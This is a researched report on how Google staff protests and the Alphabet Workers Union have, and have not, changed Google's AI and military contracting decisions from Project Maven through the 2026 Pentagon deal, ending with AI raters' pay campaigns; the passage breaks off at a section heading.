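# The Alphabet Workers Union and staff activism: what they have and have not changed in Google's AI practices

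## The first staff protests over AI and the founding of the union

Google, the main company of Alphabet Inc., develops AI models, including the Gemini family, and sells AI and computing services to businesses, schools and governments. Since 2018 some of its employees have campaigned against particular uses of that technology, at first through petitions and resignations. In January 2021 workers at Google and other Alphabet companies in the United States and Canada launched the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU), which is part of the much larger Communications Workers of America (CWA). The AWU is one of several groups active at the company, and other people organized many of the best-known protests over AI.

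These campaigns clearly made news, but their influence on Google is much harder to show. The test is whether Google changed a decision, whether the change lasted, and which workers, if any, can take credit for it. Credit is the hardest to establish because Google seldom explains a reversal at any length and staff have rarely protested alone. Academics, journalists and politicians have often pressed the same point in the same weeks. The kind of decision also matters, since a company can improve its severance terms without changing anything it does with AI.

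### Project Maven

Project Maven is a Pentagon program, begun in April 2017, that uses AI to analyze drone footage. Drones were collecting more video than analysts could watch, and the program's first task was to identify vehicles and other objects in it, in as many as 38 categories. The Pentagon wanted commercial partners for this work, and Google joined in September 2017 through another contractor, ECS Federal. The terms barred press releases unless both sides agreed.

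Google's sales staff had high hopes for the Maven deal. In an email that appeared in The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018), one of them put Google's share at $15 million over 18 months and expected spending to reach $250 million a year as the program grew. The Intercept took the larger figure as Google's expected revenue, although it could also be the program's whole budget. The email also linked Maven to the Pentagon's planned move to cloud computing, which could bring contracts worth billions. Fei-Fei Li, then chief scientist of Google's cloud business, was already warning colleagues that military AI was "red meat to the media".

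Many employees first heard of the work in late February 2018, when word spread on an internal mailing list. Some were outraged that Google would help with drone surveillance, while others thought the project raised ethical questions that the company should discuss. About a week later, in March, Conger and Cameron published the first report, *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*, relying on sources who had no permission to speak. Google told them that it was supplying open-source software for "non-offensive uses only" and that the software merely flagged images for a person to review. Diane Greene, who ran the cloud business, defended the contract at a company meeting and told staff it was worth "only" $9 million, much less than the sum in the emails.

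An open letter to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, asked him to cancel the contract and adopt a policy against military work. *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* (Shane and Wakabayashi, 2018) reports that it had more than 3,100 signatures by April 4, including those of dozens of senior engineers. A company spokesman replied that most people had signed before Google had a chance to explain the situation (reproduced in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *'The business of war'*). Signing slowed after Google gave its explanation, but the total still passed 4,000 by the start of June, which suggests that a lack of explanation was not the main problem.

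Greene and others meanwhile hosted several debates, with speakers for and against the project, but these did not satisfy everyone. In May about a dozen employees resigned. Gizmodo's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract* (2018) called these the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision. Besides objecting to the drone work, the employees felt that executives had become less open about controversial business and less willing to listen. They also complained that an ethics policy management had promised within weeks had still not appeared. Outside the company, more than 90 academics signed an open letter calling on Google to leave Maven, which Stanford CIS's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract* describes, and the Tech Workers Coalition, an activist group, ran its own petition.

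When the resignations came, the protest still seemed to have had little effect on management. Then, on June 1, Greene told her staff that the contract would end on schedule in March 2019. Bloomberg's *Google Won't Renew Pentagon AI Drone Deal After Staff Backlash* (2018) quoted her as saying "there will be no follow-on to Maven". The letter's signers got less than they had asked for. Google would finish the work it had agreed to do, and Greene's division went on pursuing JEDI, a far bigger Pentagon cloud contract.

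Six days later Pichai published the AI Principles, Google's rules for its own AI work. They ruled out weapons and other technologies whose main purpose is "to cause or directly facilitate injury to people", tools for "surveillance violating internationally accepted norms", and anything whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. A looser clause on technologies likely to cause overall harm let Google proceed where it judged that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. The principles did not include the ban on military work demanded in the letter. AFP's *Google won't use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2018) reported that Google would continue to work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. A 2024 copy of Google's *AI Principles* also warns that the list of forbidden uses "may evolve".

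The Principles had some effect at first. In October 2018 Google withdrew from bidding for the JEDI contract, saying it could not be sure that the work would fit them. But Google also said that it lacked some of the security clearances the contract required, as Scientific American's *Antiwar Movement Spreads among Tech Workers* reported. Google might have lost the bid anyway, so it gave up less by withdrawing on principle.

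Google reversed its decision on Maven and the contract ended, but the program continued, at first with Google's own technology. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's history of Maven, reports that Google's algorithms supported operations in Afghanistan until the contract expired. The Maven team kept using them, with another company maintaining them, until Apple bought that company in early 2020. Palantir, a data analysis firm, became the program's main industry partner and built much of the software platform that the military uses today. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, American forces used that platform to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran.

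Poulson's *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool* disputes the idea that Palantir took Google's place, because Amazon and Microsoft also worked on Maven. Poulson adds that Google later won a small contract to sell the Pentagon and the Army National Guard AI for processing aerial imagery, though its battlefield use is unclear. The staff had changed Google's practices for a time but had not stopped the Pentagon's AI work. Google's promise on weapons held until the company removed it in February 2025.

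Greene's remarks at the June meeting only partly show how much credit the staff deserve. Engadget's *Google reportedly won't renew its controversial military AI contract* (2018) reported that, according to three attendees, she said the backlash had been bad for the company and that Google had pursued the contract when it was actively seeking military work. "Backlash" could include criticism from academics and the press as well as employees, but the press had the story because employees talked, and much of its later coverage was about their revolt.

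The protests may not deserve all the credit. The contract had a fixed term, so Google could leave without breaking an agreement. Li's email shows that people inside the company feared for its reputation months before anyone protested, and Google's continued interest in JEDI suggests that management had not changed its mind about military customers. But the sales forecasts make it hard to argue that Google never cared about the work it gave up. Most likely, management was willing to risk a backlash over the contract but not to continue the work once employees had created one. If so, the credit goes to a loose network of several thousand employees, especially the few who resigned.

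### The ethics council

Google's next reversal came nine days after it announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC) on March 26, 2019. The council's eight outside members were to advise the company on hard questions under its AI Principles. Staff objected chiefly to one member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative think tank the Heritage Foundation, because of her positions on transgender rights and immigration. The choice of Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company, also reopened the argument over military work. Within days, more than 2,000 employees signed an open letter calling for James's removal.

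Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, withdrew from the council on March 30, before the staff letter appeared, saying it was not the right forum for him. Academics and advocacy groups were also criticizing James's appointment. Google dissolved the council on April 4. It said that ATEAC could not function as Google had wanted in the current environment, and that it would look for other ways to get outside opinions.

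Google dropped the council and did not revive it, but it is less certain than with Maven that staff protest caused the reversal. Google's reference to the "environment" could equally mean staff anger, hostile press coverage or the council's shrinking membership, and so much happened in one week that there is no good way to separate their effects. Google also lost little beyond some embarrassment by dropping the council, which had no power over products and brought in no revenue. The protesters had wanted one member removed, but ending the council also removed a source of outside advice on Google's AI, though that advice might have proved weak.

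The Alphabet Workers Union as an organization cannot take credit for either win, because ATEAC closed 21 months before the union launched and Greene made her announcement on Maven even earlier. Some of the people who later joined the union may well have signed those letters.

### Why organizers wanted something permanent

Staff founded a union even though letters had worked twice, partly because the conditions behind the early protests were disappearing. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) cites Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, as saying that the company afterwards cracked down on internal communication, closing many mailing lists and its internal social network. Word of Maven had spread on a mailing list of this kind. In 2019 Google also cut back its weekly all-staff meetings, where employees were used to questioning executives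 in public.

Organizing had become riskier. In November 2018 some 20,000 employees walked out over the company's handling of sexual misconduct. Two of the organizers, Meredith Whittaker and Claire Stapleton, later said that Google had retaliated by demoting or reassigning them. Google denied it, and both left in 2019. In November 2019 the company fired four employees who had been active in internal protests, including Rebecca Rivers, who had objected to Google's business with the US border agency. Google said they had broken its data security rules. The CWA took the matter to the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that runs union elections and rules on unfair labor practices. In December 2020 the NLRB issued a formal complaint, which is an accusation rather than a finding, that Google had interfered with protected organizing. Court documents later showed that between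 2018 and 2020 Google had run an internal campaign, Project Vivian, to turn employees against unions.

In the same month, Google clashed with Timnit Gebru, who jointly led its team on the ethics of AI, over a research paper. She and her colleagues had written about the risks of large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. Managers told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. She set conditions for staying, and Google ended her employment at once. She said the company had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. More than 2,000 employees signed a letter in protest, but Google did not take her back, so the campaign failed the first question of the test.

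Margaret Mitchell, who had led the team with her, lost access to her work accounts in January 2021. The union spoke up for Mitchell, but Google dismissed her in February. Google accused her of moving confidential files out of the company. *AI and Labor*, the Alphabet Workers Union's account of its own AI work, says instead that Google punished her for "blowing the whistle" on discrimination and unethical AI practices.

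The union's founders had been organizing in secret for more than a year when Gebru lost her job, and Mitchell was suspended after the union launched. The dates therefore don't support the claim, sometimes made, that these two cases were the reason for the union's founding. The cases did illustrate the founders' argument for a union. An open letter comes with no lawyers or funds, so its signers have nothing to fall back on if it fails. It also depends heavily on a few organizers, whom the company can dismiss. A union with dues and elected officers can continue after they leave.

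### What kind of union it is

The AWU announced itself on January 4, 2021, with ambitions well beyond pay. Its mission statement promised to "control what we work on and how it is used", and its goals, as listed in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Employees Start A Union* (2021), included the freedom to decline projects that conflict with the union's values. Maven had shown what declining a project might mean in practice. The union also wanted equal benefits for all workers whatever their employment status, so it admits contract workers, who work on Google's products but are employed by a supplier or staffing firm. Google calls them temps, vendors and contractors. Unions that set out to bargain for a company's own employees normally exclude such workers.

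The union has stayed small. It had a little over 400 members at its launch and more than 700 a week later, when Alphabet employed about 130,000 people. It reported 1,200 members by October 2022 but only about 1,400 in July 2026, nearly four years later, when Alphabet's global workforce was nearly 191,000, according to Quartz (2026). That is roughly seven members for every thousand employees. The ratio is crude because the workforce figure includes people in countries where the union does not organize and omits the contract workers it accepts, but the share would be small even after correcting for both.

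The union's size affects what it can legally do. In the United States, an employer has to negotiate with a union only if a majority of workers in a defined group support it, which the union usually proves by winning an election run by the NLRB. The AWU has never sought majority status for Alphabet as a whole. Labor organizers call it a minority union because it acts for its members without the legal right to bargain for everyone. Google therefore has no duty to meet with the AWU or sign a contract with it, and the union has no way to enforce the promise to control what members work on.

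A minority union can still collect dues, pay for legal help, run petitions, and give members who want to criticize the company a spokesperson backed by a group. It can also bring charges before the NLRB, because US law protects workers who act together over their working conditions whether or not they have a recognized union. The AWU filed such a charge within weeks of its launch, on behalf of Shannon Wait, a contract worker at a Google data center who had complained about conditions there, including limits on drinking water at work, and was suspended. The union also publicized the case, and within days she was back at work. A minority union can also help smaller groups win formal recognition. Contract workers for the internet service Google Fiber became the first AWU members to do so, in March 2022. These gains were in working conditions and did not affect AI policy.

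### The union's campaigns in 2026

The AWU's largest campaign of 2026 was about layoffs. Google cut 12,000 jobs in January 2023 and has made smaller cuts since. After a series of forums in 2024, the union launched an internal petition on January 7, 2025, with about 400 signatures. The signatories ask for guaranteed minimum severance pay and for voluntary departures before any compulsory ones. They also oppose quotas for performance ratings, which the union says force managers to mark down a fixed share of people. Google denies forcing any particular distribution of ratings, according to TechSpot. The union later demanded that workers be allowed to take severance as extended paid leave, which would give those on visas more time to find a new employer.

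By July 2026 more than 4,500 workers had signed the petition, about three times the union's membership. On July 16 more than 100 employees rallied at the headquarters in Mountain View, and a group of about 20 went to deliver the petition by hand. Three senior executives were out of their offices, so the group slid copies under their doors. KQED's *4,500 Google Employees Demand Job Security Amid Big Tech Layoffs* (2026) reported that Pichai did not meet them, but that organizers described a conversation with a member of his staff as productive. Google did not respond to KQED's request for comment.

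The union claims one success, Google's repeated offers of voluntary exit packages, which pay employees who choose to leave. According to the Alphabet Workers Union's *Googlers for Job Security* (2026), more than 70,000 people have received such an offer since the campaign began. That number covers everyone eligible, including those who stayed. The Alphabet Workers Union (2026) said in a February statement that "organizing works" and noted that Pichai had attributed the packages to listening to employees.

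That remark is real evidence, but the timing weakens it somewhat. Google made its first large offer on January 30, 2025, only 23 days after the petition appeared inside the company. A large employer would probably need longer to design such a scheme, so planning may well have begun earlier, perhaps in response to the same discontent that the union's forums had drawn on. Voluntary exits also suit a company that wants to shrink with less bad publicity. It is easier to believe the more modest claim that the union may have encouraged Google to repeat and widen the offers. The offers continued into 2026, but Google has not made them a standing rule, and the union concedes that compulsory layoffs followed one round. The other demands remain unmet.

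The union returned to AI policy in November 2026, after Google announced on November 3 that its Gemini products and Search would be off by default for American school pupils until administrators turned them on, and that Search would come with its AI features built in. A school that wanted no AI would have to do without Google Search. The AWU's petition, "Let Students Search", asked Google to let schools turn off Search's AI features and keep the rest of Search. *More than 500 Google workers petition over schools Search rule* (Young, 2026) reported that more than 500 employees had signed, and *Google employees protest AI in schools policy* (Carrillo and Schmitz, 2026) reported more than 550. Parul Koul, a software engineer and the union's president, argued that educators should make decisions about AI in the classroom, not executives who profit from its use. The union also argued that the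 staff who build Google's education products may lose their jobs if school districts lose trust in the company and leave.

Google has softened its tone, with a spokesperson saying that the approach "isn't final" and that the company would keep listening to feedback. But it had not dropped the requirement by the start of December, when *How are schools responding to Google's AI Search controversy?* (Merod, 2026) found that opposition from school district leaders and policymakers was still growing. The new controls are due in early 2027. If Google backs down before then, the union can fairly claim some of the credit, but so can many others. Senator Ed Markey wrote to Pichai ten days before the petition became public, parents and teachers demonstrated outside Google offices in six cities, and American teachers' unions condemned the plan, according to *Education unions condemn Google's attempt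 to force AI into schools* (Education International, 2026). School districts are also Google customers and, unlike the AWU, can take their business elsewhere.

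## The campaigns against Project Nimbus, the 2025 AI Principles and the Pentagon agreement

In the schools dispute, many of Google's customers want the same thing as its protesting staff. Military and government contracts are harder to fight because the customer is asking for the work that staff object to. The protesters have little to bargain with except their own labor and Google's reputation. Those were enough in the dispute over Project Maven, but they have not been enough in the larger disputes that began in 2021.

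### Project Nimbus

In 2021 Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply the Israeli government with cloud computing and AI services. That October The Guardian published a letter from employees of both companies who wanted their employers to pull out. About 90 people at Google and more than 300 at Amazon had signed it internally. The employees wrote that they were staying anonymous because they feared retaliation.

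No Tech for Apartheid, the campaign that followed, brings together workers at the two companies and outside activist groups. It is separate from the AWU. The union has since signed joint statements with it, but No Tech for Apartheid led the protests against Nimbus.

The best known of these took place on April 16, 2024, when employees held sit-ins at Google offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California. In Sunnyvale, they occupied the office of Thomas Kurian, the head of Google's cloud business. Police arrested nine people. Google fired 28 employees the next day and about 20 more the following week, and No Tech for Apartheid's *Google Goes Mask-Off* (2025) puts the total at 50. Google's head of security told staff that the protesters had taken over office space, defaced property and physically impeded their colleagues' work. Google said it had confirmed that everyone it fired took part in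 the disruption, while the organizers said some had only been bystanders.

No Tech for Apartheid argues that military contracts are "a workplace issue" because they change what the job is. The wording matters legally because US law protects joint protests over working conditions, but it is much less clear whether it protects protests over a company's choice of customers. Workers who occupy an office may lose their protection even if they are protesting over working conditions.

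In May 2024 about 200 staff at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, signed a letter urging Google to end its contracts with military organizations, but Google kept the contracts. The signatories made up roughly 5 percent of the division, according to *Google DeepMind staff call for end to military contracts*.

Google and its critics disagree about what Nimbus covers. A spokesperson told Time in April 2024 that the work was not directed at "highly sensitive or classified military workloads" relevant to weapons or intelligence. But Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, cites training materials that The Intercept obtained in 2022. They showed that Israeli ministries, including the Ministry of Defense, had access to all of Google Cloud's AI tools, including face detection and object tracking. Both accounts could be true, because access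 to a tool does not prove that the military used it for weapons or intelligence. Breese also cites a New York Times report on Israel's use of facial recognition in Gaza, but that report concerned Google Photos, a consumer service, so it is weak evidence about Nimbus.

Google also has little freedom to withdraw from Nimbus. Breese writes that the contract bars Google and Amazon from shutting down their services in Israel or denying them to particular government bodies. Google could satisfy its staff over Maven by letting the contract expire, but leaving Nimbus early would mean breaking the contract, so the sit-in protesters were asking for a much larger concession.

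### The AI Principles without their prohibitions

On February 4, 2025, Google deleted the section of its AI Principles headed "Applications we will not pursue". This removed its pledges on weapons and surveillance and its ban on AI whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights. The new principles instead say that Google's oversight should align with international law and human rights. They also say that Google will develop AI where the likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks. In 2018, a similar test applied only to uses that Google had not ruled out.

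Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, gave their reasons in a blog post. They described a global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead. They wrote that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on AI that protects people, promotes growth and supports national security.

The same day, AWU president Parul Koul objected that Google had acted "without input from its employees or the broader public", according to the union's *Statement from AWU-CWA Regarding Google Abandoning Its AI Ethics* (2025). But the Principles were company policy, and Google had no duty to bargain over them. Management was free to withdraw the promise that staff had won in 2018, and this time staff learned of the decision only after management had made it.

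No Tech for Apartheid linked the deletion to Google's retreat from its diversity programs in the same week. A senior executive had told staff that the retreat would protect government contracts from "risk", and the group inferred that Google had dropped the pledges to win military business. This inference about motive is consistent with the blog post's emphasis on national security and the deals that followed.

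Hassabis has since told staff that the principles have not changed. Alex Turner, a research scientist who resigned over the Pentagon agreement, rejects this in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026). He argues that a principle has to be a commitment made in advance, and that a promise to weigh benefits and harms case by case is not one. Turner is clearly right about the text of the principles. Hassabis has a better case if he meant Google's practice. In February 2026 Google left a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms. It officially blamed a lack of resources, but according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*, internal records showed that the withdrawal followed an ethics review. So Google's reviewers can still turn down weapons work, but no public rule requires them to anymore.

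### The Pentagon agreement

Ten months after the revision, on December 9, 2025, Google announced that Gemini would power GenAI.mil, an AI service for the Pentagon's three million personnel. The Alphabet Workers Union's executive board replied in its *AWU Statement on Google's Partnership with the U.S. Department of War* (2025) that workers had "no way of knowing which military applications our work will be used for". Maven was a distinct project that staff could identify and refuse to join, but Gemini is a general-purpose model, so anyone who improves it may also be improving a military tool.

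By February 2026 the Pentagon wanted AI companies to allow "all lawful use" of their models, including on classified networks. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, already had a Pentagon contract that ruled out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and refused to give up those limits. The Alphabet Workers Union (2026) said on February 27 that many members expected Google to give in if it faced the same demand, and urged colleagues to join the union. On the same day the AWU and six other organizations, including No Tech for Apartheid and the union branch at Google DeepMind in the UK, issued their first joint statement. *Major worker organizations unite against dangerous AI demands* (Amazon Employees for Climate Justice, 2026) called on executives at Google, Microsoft and Amazon to reject the Pentagon's terms and to be open about contracts with immigration agencies.

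Meanwhile, Turner was lobbying executives from inside the company. He had concluded that Google would ignore another petition and could manage without a hundred ordinary engineers, because an AI laboratory depends on a few people who are very hard to replace. He therefore focused on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a leader of the Gemini project, who had signed a pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. About 250 colleagues signed a private petition asking Dean to help. In March, Dean and other AI researchers signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic's case against the Pentagon.

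Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal for contracts that would rule out autonomous targeting without human control and the untargeted profiling of people. A review body under the chief scientist would advise on each contract. Management could overrule it but would have to disclose having done so in a yearly report to AI staff. Hassabis told Turner to have two senior policy people evaluate the plan. Turner says they never gave him an assessment and that senior managers kept assuring him Google would not sign an "all lawful use" deal.

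The legal brief may have had more effect on the Pentagon than on Google. The New York Times reported in March, in a passage Turner quotes, that some officials hesitated to rely on Google because it had dropped a military contract in 2018 after staff protests. The brief added to their worry that Google might back out again. This is good evidence that the Maven protest still had some influence eight years later, but it did not necessarily help the protesters, because a company with a reputation for backing out may feel it has to accept looser terms to win a customer's trust.

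On April 27, more than 600 employees sent Pichai a letter asking him to refuse classified military work. The signers included more than 20 directors and vice presidents, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). Google signed the agreement at 4 p.m. the same day, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The agreement amended an existing contract between Google and the Pentagon.

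The agreement allows use for "any lawful government purpose". That wording first came from a single anonymous source, as The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* noted, but a source also confirmed the "all lawful use" terms for Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). The Next Web described the deal as having no exceptions for surveillance or autonomous weapons. According to later, more precise reports, the contract states that Google's AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Tom's Hardware reported that Google has no right to veto lawful government decisions. Google must also help change its safety settings and filters when the government asks. Legal experts told Nolan that the stated limits do not bind the Pentagon and that the terms look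 weaker than those OpenAI had accepted.

Kent Walker, Alphabet's president of global affairs, told staff the next day that the company had "proudly" worked with defense departments and would continue to, according to the Financial Times' *Google told staff it is 'proud' of Pentagon AI contract*. A DeepMind researcher complained to Nolan that a memo on military partnerships did not explicitly acknowledge the new agreement, and that many colleagues still had not heard of it. By then, the letter had about a thousand signatures.

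The AWU had warned of this outcome two months earlier, but its public role in the dispute was mainly to issue statements. Turner and a loose group of researchers did the lobbying that reached executives and worried the Pentagon.

### Resignations and a concession on speech

Turner left Google and published his account in July. He knew of only one other person who had resigned over the deal, a director working on Android security. Dean left by early August, but Turner notes that no public information links that departure to the Pentagon. Turner's theory that one irreplaceable person could stop a contract remains untested, because there is no sign that Dean ever threatened to leave.

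Another resignation became public in October. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind in London, had worked on using AI to run electricity grids more efficiently. After returning from maternity leave in August 2025, she wrote to her team about Nimbus and asked to discuss it at a meeting. A senior manager refused. Liguori told Breese that when she posted news articles in internal channels, the company removed those containing the word "genocide" under a policy against aggressive language. She stopped work after the Pentagon deal, using sick leave and holiday, and formally resigned on October 20. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) quotes her letter urging colleagues to "stay human".

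Liguori risked a lawsuit by speaking publicly, because her contract barred her for life from disparaging Google. Colleagues in Britain began to question the same clause in their own contracts, and dozens joined an internal discussion about it. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* that one of them told The Washington Post that even if Google could not enforce the clause, it was meant "to basically intimidate people".

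In early November a Google executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticize it after leaving. New employees will no longer face the restriction, but existing contracts will not change, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag* (2026). Current staff therefore have to rely on the company's assurance. The concession is also smaller than it might appear, because British law already voids any contract term that prevents a worker from making a protected whistleblowing disclosure.

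Liguori and her colleagues deserve much of the credit for the change to Google's rule about employees' speech. Google reversed course within about two weeks of her resignation, and few people outside the company had raised the issue. Google left its military contracts alone, but the change may still matter for AI policy later, because Maven became public only after employees talked to reporters.

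### Why Maven went differently

The table compares Maven with the two later contract disputes. It omits the 2025 revision of the AI Principles because staff had no chance to organize before it happened. The percentages are based on Alphabet's approximate workforce at the time of each letter, so they are rough, but the differences between them are too large for that to matter much.

| Dispute | Signatures and share of workforce | Retaliation | Contract terms | Outcome |
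|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maven, 2018 | Over 4,000 of 85,000 (nearly 5%) | No known firings over the letter | Fixed term, ending in March 2019 | Google did not renew |
| Nimbus, 2021–2024 | About 90 of 150,000 in 2021 (0.06%) | About 50 fired after the 2024 sit-ins | Google reportedly may not cut off service | Contract continues |
| Classified Pentagon work, 2026 | Over 600 of 191,000 (0.3%), later about 1,000 (0.5%) | No known firings over the letter | No veto for Google over lawful use | Google signed the day it received the letter |

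The smaller number of signatures may be only part of the explanation. Even at its later total, the 2026 letter had about a ninth of Maven's share of the workforce. But the Maven campaign had three months to grow before Google gave way, while the 2026 signers were trying to stop a negotiation that the company never announced to them. A high share also doesn't guarantee success. About 5 percent of DeepMind signed the 2024 letter, and Google did not end the contracts, though its 200 signers were much easier to ignore than Maven's 4,000.

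Fear of dismissal probably kept some people from signing. Google had fired about 50 people in 2024, and the first Nimbus letter was already anonymous in 2021. Laura Nolan, who resigned over Maven, says that layoffs have weakened employees' position, and the closing of internal channels has made organizing harder. These are plausible reasons why the protest was small, but they explain less well why management dismissed the concerns of the senior people who did sign.

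The job market is also a poor explanation for the failure of the Nimbus campaign. Technology companies were hiring heavily in 2021, yet only about 90 Google employees signed the first letter. In 2026 layoffs threatened many ordinary engineers, but leading AI researchers could still find work easily. If the job market were the main cause, these researchers should have kept more influence than they did. Few of them resigned, however, so they may have had influence that they never used.

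Google's ability to leave a contract, which it had with Maven but not with Nimbus, may explain the different outcomes better than the contract's size. Nimbus is worth far more than the Maven contract was, but Google also gave up the larger deals it had hoped Maven would bring, and it withdrew from the bidding for JEDI, which was worth up to $10 billion.

By 2026 politics had made it riskier to refuse the Pentagon, as Anthropic's experience showed. When the company kept its two limits, the Pentagon labeled it a "supply chain risk" and told the military and defense contractors to stop using its products within six months. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth at first said contractors must stop all use of Claude, even outside their military work, but later backed down on that point. A federal judge blocked enforcement of the label, but the case was still going on when Google signed. Google also sells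 widely to government and faces antitrust cases, so its executives had reason to fear similar treatment.

Anthropic's refusal shows that an AI company could say no and keep operating. It is weaker evidence about the power of staff, because Anthropic's leaders did not need employees to force them to refuse. OpenAI is a closer comparison. It signed a Pentagon deal under the same administration, then faced dissent from employees, a customer boycott and at least one senior resignation. Nolan reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. So some protest worked despite political pressure, though OpenAI's customers may have had more influence than its staff.

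Google could also point out that refusing would not have kept AI off classified networks, because OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms. It could have made the same argument in 2018, when Amazon and Microsoft were willing to work on Maven, but it still left the project. The argument was probably more persuasive in 2026 because the Pentagon had just punished the one company that refused.

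Google was already holding on to the Nimbus contract before the 2023 layoffs and before the present administration took office, so neither can explain the whole pattern. In the case of the Pentagon agreement, the punishment of Anthropic and the rivals' deals came within weeks of each other, so there is no good way to measure their effects separately. The effects of fear, layoffs and closed communication channels are also hard to separate, because all three make protests smaller and all grew worse over the same years. Another possibility is that Google's leaders always wanted military work and that Maven was an exception because it was small and easy to leave. A large protest against a contract that was about to expire would be a better test of these explanations, but neither Nimbus nor the Pentagon agreement provided one.

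## Contract workers who rate Google's AI: pay gains and their reversal

Most of the people who protested against Google's military contracts were well-paid Google employees. The AWU has also organized raters, the contract workers who evaluate Google's search results, advertisements and chatbot answers. A rater might check that a search for "carrot cake recipe" brings up relevant pages, or that an airfare advertisement does not appear next to news of a plane crash. Google assigns the raters' tasks, but suppliers employ them. Google told NPR in 2023 that at least 10,000 people worldwide did this work, according to Michigan Public's *Google's 'Ghost Workers' are demanding to be seen by the tech giant*. The raters' campaign was mainly about pay, and the union has a stronger claim to have won something here than in any of its AI policy campaigns.

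### The pay standard that left raters out

In 2022 some American raters earned as little as $10 an hour. Many worked for RaterLabs, a subsidiary of the Australian company Appen. RaterLabs' only known client was Google.

Google had announced in April 2019 that its US suppliers must pay at least $15 an hour from 2020. From 2022 they also had to provide health insurance, eight paid sick days a year, 12 weeks of paid parental leave and other benefits. But Google's *US Wages & Benefits Standards* limited the policy to workers with a badge or access to the company's internal systems. Suppliers could also withhold the benefits from anyone who averaged less than 30 hours a week on Google's work.

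Raters met neither condition. They worked from home on their own devices, could work for several companies at once, and had no badge or system access, according to a Google spokesperson in Engadget's *Google's 'raters' are pushing for $15 an hour*. RaterLabs capped their hours at 26 a week. The union said raters' pay "directly contradicts" the 2019 standard, but the standard's wording supports Google. The union made a stronger case in a petition that acknowledged the exclusion and asked Google to end it.

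### What the raises were worth

In May 2022 the AWU published an open letter to Prabhakar Raghavan, who then ran Search and advertising, asking Google to apply the standard to raters. As a minority union, the AWU could not force anyone to negotiate, but RaterLabs managers met its members on October 26. In December Appen announced the first raises in RaterLabs' history, to $14 or $14.50 an hour depending on experience, starting January 1, 2023. CODE-CWA's *In Response to Worker Demands*, a union press release, adds that Appen held talks with Google before announcing the raises.

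The union valued the raises at about $10 million a year for 3,000 to 5,000 workers, or about $2,000 to $3,300 each. A raise of $4 an hour would be worth about $6,000 a year to someone working 29 hours a week, the cap that Appen introduced soon afterwards. The union's estimate would fit a $4 raise only if raters averaged 10 to 16 paid hours a week. Many raters may have worked well below the cap, but the average raise was probably also less than $4, because some raters had already been earning up to $13 an hour.

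On February 1, 2023, about 50 workers rallied at Google's headquarters, where raters delivered a petition to Raghavan's office. The union also rallied in New York. Within weeks, Appen promised to raise pay again, to $15 an hour, and increased the cap on weekly hours from 26 to 29. The extra three hours were worth nearly $2,200 a year at $14 an hour, but the new cap was still one hour short of Google's threshold for benefits, and raters still had no health insurance or sick leave.

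Vice's *The Invisible Workers Who Train Google's Algorithm Fought for $15/Hr and Won* reported in February 2023 that raters "will now be paid" $15 an hour, but the raise did not take effect then. Alba (2023), in *Thousands of Google contractors just got a raise after union protested*, cites an email promising workers the new rate by the end of 2023. The union said in late June that raters were still earning less than $15. If Appen kept its promise, the rate took effect in the second half of the year.

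For a rater who had earned $10 an hour and worked every permitted hour, the two raises and the higher cap on hours increased annual pay from about $13,500 to $22,600. But raters could not always find enough work. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by Alphabet Workers Union and TechEquity, includes a survey of 160 American data workers. Two-thirds said they spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30 percent said their employer paid them for time without tasks. These figures are only a rough guide to conditions at Appen, because the sample was small and may have included workers who did not rate for Google, and because the union helped run the survey.

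The union deserves much of the credit for the raises. RaterLabs had never given one before, and the first came about two months after its managers met the union. The case for crediting the union with the second is a little weaker, because that raise also followed a Bloomberg report on raters' pay and benefits. Competition for workers in 2022 may also have made Appen more willing to pay, but the union had put the demand to Appen and kept it in public view. Google did not change its own standard, and its spokesperson continued to say that suppliers managed raters' pay and benefits.

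### Lost jobs and claims of retaliation

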